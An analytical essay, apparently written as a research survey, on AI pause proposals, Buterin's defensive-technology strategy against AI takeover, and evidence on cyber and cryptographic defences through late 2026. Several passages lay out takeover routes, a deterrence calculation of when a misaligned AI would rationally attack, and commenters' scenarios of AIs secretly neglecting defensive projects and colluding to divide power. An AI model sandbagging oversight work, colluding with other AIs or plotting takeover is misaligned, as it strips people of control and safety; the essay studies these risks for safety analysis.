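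Whether unilateral stopping is a good idea depends heavily on how dangerous Plan C is. Suppose people have a 90% chance of surviving if there is a global pause, and a campaign for SURA would raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 15% but cut the chance of surviving without one by a fifth. These numbers are invented, like the ones in the plague example.

| Chance of surviving without a pause | Overall chance before the campaign | Overall chance after it |
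|---|---|---|
| 50%, falling to 40% | 54% | 47.5% |
| 10%, falling to 8% | 18% | 20.3% |

Alexander thinks the campaign does harm if Plan C gives people an even chance and helps if Plan C is close to hopeless. He also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely, and if so it does harm in both cases. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even without a global pause, though he admits the direction of the effect is unclear.

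### Buterin's objection to Plan C

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November, Buterin argued against Plan C largely from Alexander's own earlier work. In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017), Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people.

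Buterin wrote that Plan C is the exact opposite of these ideals. Any company can decide that it is the good one and must therefore win. He compared Plan C with the openly domineering talk of some American technologists and concluded that the two differ in tone but amount to basically the same thing. He prefers the rule of treating others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly by this rule because, if several companies follow the plan, each may see the others as a threat and speed up.

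This is much the same objection he had made to Aschenbrenner, except that a company now gains the lead. EconoTimes reports that he also questioned whether plans to share the wealth from AI would give people in other countries any enforceable claim to it.

Plan C also has a practical problem, which is that the pause can last only as long as the lead. If the less careful companies are six months behind and keep going, the leaders have at most six months to make their AI safe, but Lifland thinks the work needs many years. A good lead might still be much better than none, but Plan C depends on the problem being easier than Lifland expects.

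### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered that Buterin had neglected his actual preferences. In the part of his reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he repeats that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. His second is for the most safety-minded companies to work out a pause among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail. He also favours win-win bargaining, but he rejects the idea that if bargaining fails, people should pressure whichever side they think is better into surrendering.

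He offered several analogies, though he considers none of them perfect. He thinks both main American parties are full of liars, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask them to drop out. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons by treaty, but he would not ask one to disarm while its enemies stay armed.

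Pace responded with cases in which the supposedly better side is doing the dangerous thing itself. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, and then plans to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too?

Alexander's comparisons fit if the main danger is that the wrong people will control superintelligence, because then it matters a great deal who builds it. Pace's case is closer if the main danger is that nobody will be able to control it, since a slightly more careful builder would improve the odds only slightly. The analogy to nuclear weapons falls in between, because a country can deter its enemies without ever firing its weapons, whereas Plan C ends with somebody releasing a superintelligence.

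Alexander's complaint about surrender also applies less to Buterin than to stricter supporters of SURA. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin said that people who consider their work at an AI company too dangerous could resign and speak out, move to work with purely social benefits, or leave the field without a public protest.

### Safety if superintelligence is near

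Buterin did not rely on superintelligence being far away. His essay describes how he would pursue AI safety if he were more convinced that it was coming and more opposed to open-weight models, while keeping the ethics he had learned from Alexander. His wider answer is to distribute defensive AI tools so that no single organisation gets a decisive advantage. EconoTimes also describes his suggestion of a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions so that one organisation could not easily control them all.

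Like the soft pause, the sandbox could let several parties share control of AI. But it would apply to only one model, leaving hospitals and banks free to use other models. The sandbox would also make that model harder to copy in full, and so less likely to escape, because a complete copy would need pieces from every site.

The drawback is that the system would be slow. A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and each fragment requires a calculation that passes through all the model's layers in order. If the layers were on three continents, connected by a 30,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, the signal would take about 150 milliseconds to go round, which limits a simple version of the system to six or seven fragments a second in any one conversation. That is fast enough for a person to read, and the system could handle many conversations at once, but training a model this way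 would be far slower. The sandbox also wouldn't stop a rival from building an ordinary model in one place, so it would still need some agreement on limits.

### Pausing first to see who follows

A company can pause AI development early without stopping for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a pause in which a leading company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. Its staff move to alignment and product work, and training resumes if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. Irving argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of this idea and admitted as much deep into his post.

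Alexander thought it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others did. Irving disagrees, because such a promise would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals intend, which companies don't usually do. A company that pauses first can also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with everyone else.

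As a rough comparison, suppose a company is six months ahead and pauses for two. If nobody follows, it has four months of lead left. If there is a 10% chance that others join in a two-year pause, the company has given up two months of lead for an average of 2.4 months of shared pause. Its staff also worked on alignment during those two months, though they probably learned less than they would have from the more advanced models of the final stage. So even a small chance of success could make the attempt worthwhile.

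Irving's plan still relies on some ambiguous evidence, because the company must eventually decide whether others have responded. A rival could promise to pause next month, or stop its large training runs while continuing its research. Managers who want to resume will find it easy to conclude that the pause has failed. Lifland's plan has the same difficulty on a national scale, since somebody would have to judge when the talks with China had failed.

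A conditional pause partly fits Buterin's principle, because the company limits itself before asking anything of others and gains no power over them. But the company still decides whether to pause, and its money and market position depend on continuing. Freese (2026), in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns*, argues that somebody outside the race needs the legitimate power to stop it. Irving's version could gradually move in that direction, because the company would work with other companies and countries to strengthen its definition of a pause.

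## Defensive technology as the answer to an AI takeover

Slowing AI only buys time, no matter who has the power to do it. In 2025, Buterin wrote that liability and the soft pause both "have holes in them" and that people needed something more stable to buy time for. He proposed the defensive technologies he had already recommended in 2023.

In the 2023 statement, Buterin wrote that the defensive domains could make the next century safer and freer but did not yet address "the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI. For that he turned to merging people with machines. In the 2025 restatement, he asked how an AI would take over the world, and each of his three answers matched one of the defensive domains from 2023.

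| How an AI could take over | Defence | Who liability could push to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks into computers | Cyber defence | Owners of servers and other equipment that an AI could hijack |
| It releases a pandemic | Biodefence | Owners of laboratory equipment |
| It persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other | Information defence | Businesses that profit from false advertising |

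The fourth domain, macro physical defence, has no corresponding takeover route. This gap is odd, because an AI with enough robots could take over by force, and Buterin had worried about robot armies in 2023.

Buterin argued that liability can "very efficiently motivate all parts of the world" to adopt these defences. The argument works best for computers, where he wanted to make owners liable if an AI hijacked their machines. For persuasion, he cited Taiwan, which had begun to experiment with liability for false advertising. A platform that must compensate people who lose money to a fake advertisement has a reason to check who is paying for its advertisements. Such checks would also make it harder for an AI to buy influence under a false name, but they wouldn't stop it from persuading people in private conversation.

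Liability helps least with pandemics. It gives a laboratory a reason to protect its DNA synthesiser, but gives a restaurant little reason to clean its air, since customers who catch a virus can rarely prove where they caught it. Fire safety is probably a better model for buildings. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials and meeting the fire code. A code applies to every building, whether or not there is a victim who can sue. Nielsen also passes on an observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of what San Francisco property does. So if biological disasters became bad enough, a rich country could probably afford to make its buildings much safer.

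### The outbreak of 2042

Buterin's fullest picture of biodefence is an imagined pandemic scare in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and analysis of social media have already helped stop two potential pandemics. This time prediction markets, where people bet on future events, show a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists sequenced the virus the day before the story begins. Most people do nothing yet, because they rely on filters and ventilation to clean the air. The protocol is to wear a mask if an air tester detects the virus and to stay at home after a positive test. About 60% of people follow it, and two months later the disease has disappeared, although simulations show it might have been five times worse than Covid.

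Buterin wrote that these measures pushed transmission below 1. He meant the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Here is one way the scene could work, with invented numbers apart from the 60% who follow the protocol:

1. Without any protection, each infected person infects 4 others, so R = 4.
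2. Clean air prevents 60% of those infections, which leaves R = 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.
3. The protocol prevents 70% of the infections that a person who follows it would otherwise cause. Since 60% of people follow it, it prevents 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the remaining infections and leaves 58%.
4. Together, the two measures give R = 4 × 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.93.

Neither measure would be enough by itself. Without clean air, R would be 2.3, and it would still be 1.2 if everyone followed the protocol. With clean air, the outbreak shrinks if at least about 54% of people follow the protocol. This is good support for Buterin's political argument. In 2023, he had hoped for public health without "the sledgehammer of social compulsion". The filters provide much of the reduction in transmission without anyone's cooperation, so a government can leave masks and tests voluntary.

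However, an R of 0.93 is too high for the disease to disappear in two months. If each round of infections takes five days, there are 12 rounds in two months, and 0.93 to the 12th power is about 0.42. An outbreak with 1,000 new cases in the first round would still have about 420 in the last. To shrink to a single case, the outbreak would need an R of about 0.56. Filters that prevented 75% of infections would come close by lowering R to 0.58. A vaccine could also help if people received it within a few weeks.

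Buterin's scene also depends on constant monitoring, with thousands of people contributing readings from their devices. Zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy, which adds random noise to data to reveal little about any one person, make it harder for anyone to leak or misuse the readings. Nielsen observes that surveillance has often been important in making dangerous technologies safer, but that it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. He finds these techniques promising but thinks nobody yet understands how to build surveillance that reliably protects people's freedom by design.

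Nobody in the story tries to defeat the defences, but a hostile AI could release several viruses at once, choose ones that the testers miss, or break into the testers beforehand.

### Surviving and thriving

The restatement also adds an axis, which Buterin labelled "survive vs thrive", to the 2023 chart of defensive domains. The axis runs from tools that protect people to tools that improve their lives.

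The new axis fixed a structural problem in the 2023 essay, two hopeful parts of which did not follow from its argument about defence. One was the path towards merging with AI, and the other was tools for reaching agreement, such as pol.is, which Buterin had admitted to shoehorning into the category of defence. Buterin later summarized the effect as a plan for a safer and more democratic world followed by "by the way here are some unrelated ideas" about superintelligence. With the new axis, pol.is no longer has to count as a defence, and brain-computer interfaces appear on the same chart as vaccines.

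He argued that the tools at the two ends of the axis are closely related and sometimes the same. Solar panels and batteries can keep a town running if an attack cuts off the grid, and they provide clean power for economic growth the rest of the time. The company Openwater makes small, cheap imaging devices that could help doctors treat microclots or viruses that linger in the body, and could also help build brain-computer interfaces. This second example connects biodefence to merging with AI, which had seemed unrelated in 2023.

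Tools that defend against an AI takeover and also have everyday benefits should spread faster, because people will buy solar panels to save money even if they have never thought about a takeover. For the same reason, these tools least need a movement to promote them. Wastewater monitoring and mask stockpiles do little for anyone in a year without an outbreak, so they are more likely to arrive late. Some of the links between defence and other benefits are also speculative, such as Buterin's suggestion that if lingering viruses turn out to cause Alzheimer's disease, dealing with them may be the key to solving ageing.

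### Fast enough to protect people

In 2023, a technology belonged in the program if it made defence easier compared with attack. The 2025 restatement also requires defences to "come fast enough to be there to protect us" in a world with superintelligent AI. Buterin mentioned this standard almost in passing, while complaining that closed, proprietary projects make people care too much about which team wins. It is much stricter than the old one. An AI may need only one of the three routes to take over, so the readiness gap has to be zero or less for each of them.

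He also reported that the first year's work was "bearing fruit". He listed progress on open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air, the continued success of Community Notes and a breakout year for prediction markets. Governments and social media had begun using zero-knowledge proofs, and developers had built open-source imaging tools. He also included the d/acc day at Devcon as a sign of progress.

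The list records progress but gives no rate, threshold or metric, so nobody can use it to tell whether the defences will arrive in time. For example, it includes growing recognition of clean air, but not how many buildings have clean air, how many need it or how quickly the number is rising. Suppose 2% of buildings have good filters, the defence needs 60%, and the share doubles every two years. Reaching 60% would take about ten years. If superintelligence arrived in five, only about 11% of buildings would have the filters, even though every annual report would have shown rapid progress.

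### The reply to *AI 2027*

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) compared his defences with a specific attack. In the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, an AI named Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

Buterin mainly objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are today. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He examined the three routes to takeover and concluded that each is "far from a slam-dunk".

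For pandemics, he estimated that better air could cut transmission 4-fold, telling people immediately that they are infected 3-fold, and a fairly crude boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R of roughly 12 to 18 when nobody is immune, so the defences would just about stop it. The result depends heavily on how many people have them. If only half of transmission happens in places with clean air, the 4-fold cut shrinks to 1.6-fold, and the three defences together would lower an R of 15 only to about 2.

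Buterin was even more optimistic about computer security. A superintelligent bug finder will expose many flaws to attackers if only they have it, but if everyone has one, developers can find and fix the flaws before releasing their software. He acknowledged that most security experts are less hopeful. Part of his evidence was also weak, since he took a trend of falling bug rates from a survey by an AI research tool.

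Buterin wanted each person to have an AI on their own device, loyal to them, to defend against persuasion by warning them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app, Message Checker, already scans messages on people's phones for rumours and suspicious links. Equipping everyone would take too long on the scenario's timetable, so he suggested that protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

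The three defences also depend on one another. Filters and virus detectors will protect whole populations only if local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, the AI can't hack every region's defences at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three held would be 51%.

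Buterin argued that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position, though he did not promise that people would win a biological war with a superintelligence. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, its present position at 80 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 80%, so imperfect defences could be enough to stop it. Deterrence is weakest when the AI has little to lose. If it expects people to shut it down soon and values its position at only 20, it should attack if its chance of success is above 20%.

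He also said his argument depended mainly on no single actor getting very far ahead of everyone else, which would make defence unrealistic. In the 80,000 Hours interview he had described the worst case, in which whoever first discovers a sudden leap uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. He therefore wanted technology to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power. He still favoured slowing superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He also called alignment work good, which he had not done in the restatement. His slogan for defence was to "armor the sheep" and do less to "hunt down all the wolves".

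### The answers on LessWrong

Kokotajlo answered the reply point by point on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. He agreed with much of it, including that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, that real events would be messier than the scenario, and that building a single dominant AI is a dangerous plan. He mainly disagreed about who would build and run the defences.

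In the scenario, nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late, so people have no trustworthy assistant to protect them from persuasion. There is also no friendly AI in second place. Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would absorb or crush their competitors, and he feared that even a six-month lead would be too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

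Another commenter, abramdemski, pointed out that the best AIs would be the ones developing the defences. If those AIs were misaligned and working together, they could fail to build the defences that would stop them, or build poor versions. This is a serious problem for Buterin's case on computer security, because an AI that can write flawless software may not do so. Having more companies might not help much, since they would train their AIs with similar methods and data. If four companies each had an independent 30% chance of building a trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76%, but it would be 30% if they all succeeded or failed together.

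Tom Davidson defended Buterin on several points. He thought a six-month lag seemed fine, since the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years to build. He also suggested that an AI's makers could catch it holding back by asking both the AI and human experts for their 50 most promising defensive projects, and becoming suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo replied, in the discussion under his own post, that the AI could run plenty of impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. He thought some employees would suspect the worst but be unable to convince the rest. He accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and insisted on building defences, but he expected its leaders to trust the AI.

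Lukas Finnveden worried that several misaligned AIs would cooperate to overthrow people and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people and expose the others. People can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible, but an AI planning a coup can't, because it is already breaking the law. Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could judge which AI was telling the truth once all the AIs were far cleverer than they were.

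Kokotajlo also raised the threat missing from Buterin's three routes, an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. He argued that France would still have to defeat that army even if its power grid and computer networks could resist superintelligent hacking. He disagreed with the slogan about sheep for a similar reason, arguing that society deals with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. Buterin had made nearly the same point in 2023, writing that he did not want a world where everyone has to wear literal body armour. They therefore agree that some threats require going after the attacker, but Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is one of them.

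Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, meaning delusions that develop or worsen as a person talks to a chatbot. This is only one example, but in it AI caused the harm before the defence was ready.

These answers are strongest against defences that people would ask AI to build at the last minute, and weaker against simple defences already in place. An air filter installed in 2027 will still clean the air in 2030 whoever controls the best AI, and anyone with a particle counter can check that it works. But an AI with years to prepare could look for ways around the filter. A commenter named Viliam suggested that such an AI could make people who prepare for disasters look ridiculous, or poison the water as well as the air.

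Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, showing what people would build, when events would start to differ from the original, and how the misaligned AIs would fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would run into problems, but said he hoped to be wrong. The challenge was useful because a scenario with dates would have to include the rates of progress that Buterin's list left out.

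### Whether defences only buy time

A different objection came from a debate about alignment research. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. Chris Leong replied in a comment on Jacobine (2025), *ASI existential risk*, a forum post that linked to Nielsen's essay. Leong argued that imperfect defences, including d/acc, "only buy time", while an aligned superintelligence, if it is possible, could be far more reliable than any human institution and provide a stable long-term solution. If Leong is right, Buterin's defences are a stopgap too, like liability and the soft pause.

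Imperfect defences can provide lasting safety if they improve quickly enough, though Leong's objection is correct if they never improve. Suppose the defences have a 2% chance of failing catastrophically each year. If that risk stays constant, the chance that they last a century is only 13%, and failure eventually becomes practically certain. If the annual risk halves every decade, the chance of lasting a century rises to 67% and hardly falls after that.

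The best reply to Leong is that alignment doesn't provide permanent safety either. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that a civilization has to solve the alignment problem repeatedly. Even if superintelligent AIs replaced people, they would have to worry about whether their own successors would turn on them. He also thinks safeguards inside an AI are unstable, because other people can remove them or build a version without them. One research group spent only a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model to give far more help with making pandemic agents. Nielsen compares relying on aligned AI to making matches "safe", when people control fire mainly by changing the world around the match, with better materials, alarms and institutions.

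Leong could answer that an aligned superintelligence would stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. It might, but everyone would then depend on that one system staying aligned indefinitely. Buterin made a similar point about the better ending of *AI 2027*, saying he could not see how the people in it would ever stop depending on a single superintelligent mind.

The comparison with fire also makes defence look easier than it is, because a fire doesn't seek out unprotected buildings, as a hostile AI could. Nielsen warns that defences won't necessarily grow as fast as the number of threats, since many have to wait for institutions to change. If the 2% annual risk doubled every decade, the chance of surviving thirty years would be 24%, compared with 70% if the risk halved every decade.

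## Whether defences have kept pace with AI

Buterin asked that defences arrive early enough to protect people in a world with superintelligent AI. By December 2026, there was almost two years of evidence on the takeover routes he named, through computers, pandemics and persuasion. Cryptography belongs to the computer route, but it needs separate treatment because events in late 2026 cast doubt on some of its foundations.

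### How quickly AI improved

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models tested on different ones. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It gained 24 points over GPT-5 in 15 months, or about 19 a year. In September, Epoch AI had estimated the pace since late 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the newest models improved faster than the trend.

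A point on this scale doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) uses a more concrete measure, the share of research tasks given to OpenAI's agents that they completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. A general rise in ability is therefore a poor guide to how good AI has become at any one kind of attack or defence.

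Defences have no equivalent of the Epoch index, because there is no obvious way to combine counts of clean buildings and patched computers into one number. The comparison with AI has to be made domain by domain, and even within a domain, AI and defences are rarely measured in the same units.

### Computer security

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

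The UK's AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. However, nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that the model could defeat a company with a good security team.

Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. This is less favourable to defenders than the reverse would be, because finding a flaw also helps the software's maker fix it, while a working attack is mostly useful to attackers.

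Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let more than 40 organisations use Mythos Preview to secure their own software and the open-source software they rely on. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. When Glasswing was announced, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. That was a very early count, but it shows how quickly a model that is good at finding bugs can create a backlog for the people who have to fix them.

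AI can also help fix flaws in software. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a two-year contest in which seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software. Together the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and repaired 61%. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

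A repair protects only the people who install it, and installation is much slower. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) examined flaws in devices that connect company networks to the internet, a favourite target for attackers. Owners fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. Attackers were speeding up even before the latest AI models. Mandiant, Google's security company, measured the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw, excluding flaws attacked before a patch existed. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023.

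These two studies cover different sets of flaws, but a rough calculation shows which delay matters most. If owners patch half of the remaining exposed devices every 32 days, the share still exposed after t days is 0.5^(t/32).

| Time until half of owners have the patch | Still exposed if attacks start on day 5 | Still exposed if attacks start on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 90% | 98% |
| 7 days | 61% | 91% |
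| 1 day | 3% | 50% |

Faster attacks make little difference in the first row because nearly everyone is already exposed on day 5. Writing the patch in 45 minutes doesn't help much either if owners then take a month to install it. The same delay would have used up much of Glasswing's two-month head start. If a maintainer needed four weeks to check a report and write the patch, only half of the owners would have been safe when the head start ended.

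An emergency in October 2026 tested this with real software. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Attackers had broken into decoy servers by 26 October, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass attacks.

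This was a fairly good result for defence. AI helped friendly researchers find the flaws first, and the worst fears had not come true after five days. But some of the best-staffed sites in the world protected themselves by partly shutting down, which is harder for a hospital or a bank. Small sites had to rely on their hosting companies or on luck.

The most ambitious way to escape this race is formal verification, in which a programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires and a computer checks every step. This used to take far too much work for most software. The best-known example, seL4, is the core of an operating system and has only about 8,700 lines of code, yet its proof took roughly 20 person-years.

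AI has made proofs much easier to produce. When *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on small programming problems, o4-mini proved its code correct only 3.6% of the time on a single attempt. In September 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents, working under one researcher, finished the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Software differs from pure mathematics because a theorem comes with a precise statement, whereas somebody has to write a program's specification and may leave something out. Still, the main obstacle for seL4 was the effort of producing the proof, and that effort is falling quickly. Evidence is missing on what share of important software has such proofs.

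### Cryptography

Cryptography has long been the clearest case of a technology that favours defence. Elliptic curves are the mathematical structure behind many digital signatures and much web encryption. On a typical curve, a user needs a few hundred simple steps to sign a message, while the best attack that anyone had published would take about 2^128 steps. A machine doing 10^18 steps a second would need around ten trillion years to complete that attack. Doubling the key length squares the attacker's work but makes the user's work only several times greater.

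All of this depends on nobody finding a shorter method. If someone reduced the work to 2^80 steps, the same machine would need two weeks. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that cryptographers have proved that breaking many systems would require solving a certain mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. AI improved most in 2026 on questions of this kind.

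People had planned for one shorter method, which needs a large enough quantum computer and would break both elliptic curves and RSA, another widely used system. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements built on different mathematics. The transition was meant to be slow. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the timetable in October. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), federal bodies would have until 2030 to replace the methods for agreeing on secret keys and until 2031 to replace those for signatures, and NIST would disallow the old methods after 2035.

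Five weeks after that report came out, the US government told people to hurry. On 2 December, the NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency, and two other federal cyber offices published a joint statement on discoveries, disclosed by American AI companies, that affect the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts. Both descriptions could be accurate if an attack is possible but so expensive that only a government could afford it, and then only against a few targets.

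On the same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster transition (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately discovered the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so better programming can't remove them, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping their methods secret and have brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

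#### What may have broken

None of these statements names an algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst was less sure. Valsorda had relied partly on which algorithms the advisory still allowed, but Hurst noted that the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the same ones, so they would have appeared with or without a new attack.

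Other hints favour Valsorda's reading but do not settle the matter. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company the government or the labs had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one widely used curve was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought everyone was reading too much into the advisories, and nine Bitcoin developers knew of no concrete attack.

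The Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the research on Ethereum, began to respond before any of this. On 23 November it made defence against quantum computers and AI its highest priority and doubled its protocol security team, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The plan relies on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. They have much less mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit than elliptic curves do. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) expected the research to continue beyond 2027.

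On 6 December the foundation went further and warned people to consider BN254, a curve that many zero-knowledge proofs rely on, insecure even against ordinary computers. It did not estimate how much protection the curve has left. *Is Ethereum Quantum Resistant?* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the foundation advised users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who paid whom, to withdraw their money calmly over the coming weeks. The weakness did not put the blockchain itself or ordinary wallets at risk, as *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) also stresses. BN254 was already a weak choice, since research in 2016 had lowered the estimated number of steps needed to break it from about 2^128 to around 2^100, so its failure would be less surprising than that of a stronger curve.

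Buterin commented the same day on BLS12-381, the stronger curve that Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks. He called it "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe" (Halvorsen 2026, *Buterin*). He made clear that he was relying on unverified rumours, so his comment is evidence of how seriously he took the news, not of what the AI models found.

#### Whether encryption still favours defenders

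The claim that encryption favours defenders now depends on whether the mathematics holds and whether people can replace it in time if it fails. The replacement standards appear sound for now. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards, and outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no danger to anything in use. Valsorda took some comfort from this, because it suggests the labs have been attacking the new standards too and this was the best they could find. However, the same labs had kept their most serious results on the older systems secret, so the published work is only a partial guide to what they have found.

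The second condition looks worse. Suppose other people rediscover the weaknesses by the end of 2027, an invented date. The readiness gap then depends on who is migrating:

| Who is migrating | Planned date | Readiness gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | About half a year early |
| Ethereum | End of 2027, as a goal | None |
| US agencies, for agreeing on keys | 2030 | At least two years late |
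| US agencies, for signatures | 2031 | At least three years late |
| Everyone still using the old methods when NIST disallows them | End of 2035 | Eight years late |

NIST (2026) issued a short statement on 3 December. As Soghoian summarises it, the agency remains confident in its new standards and will soon publish a faster timetable, so some of these gaps should shrink.

Cloudflare reported that the share of human web traffic on its network with post-quantum encryption rose from 29% to 52% during 2025. Signatures are further behind, since replacing them means replacing the certificates that websites use to prove who they are. Spies can record an encrypted message today and read it after a breakthrough, so a later upgrade won't protect it. A forged signature, however, causes harm only if somebody still trusts the old method when the forgery appears.

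Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the best measure of readiness may be how quickly an organisation can change its encryption algorithms. To do so, it first has to find the old ones. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that secure ordinary websites, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. This takes staff and testing, and Soghoian fears that a panicked upgrade could knock important systems offline.

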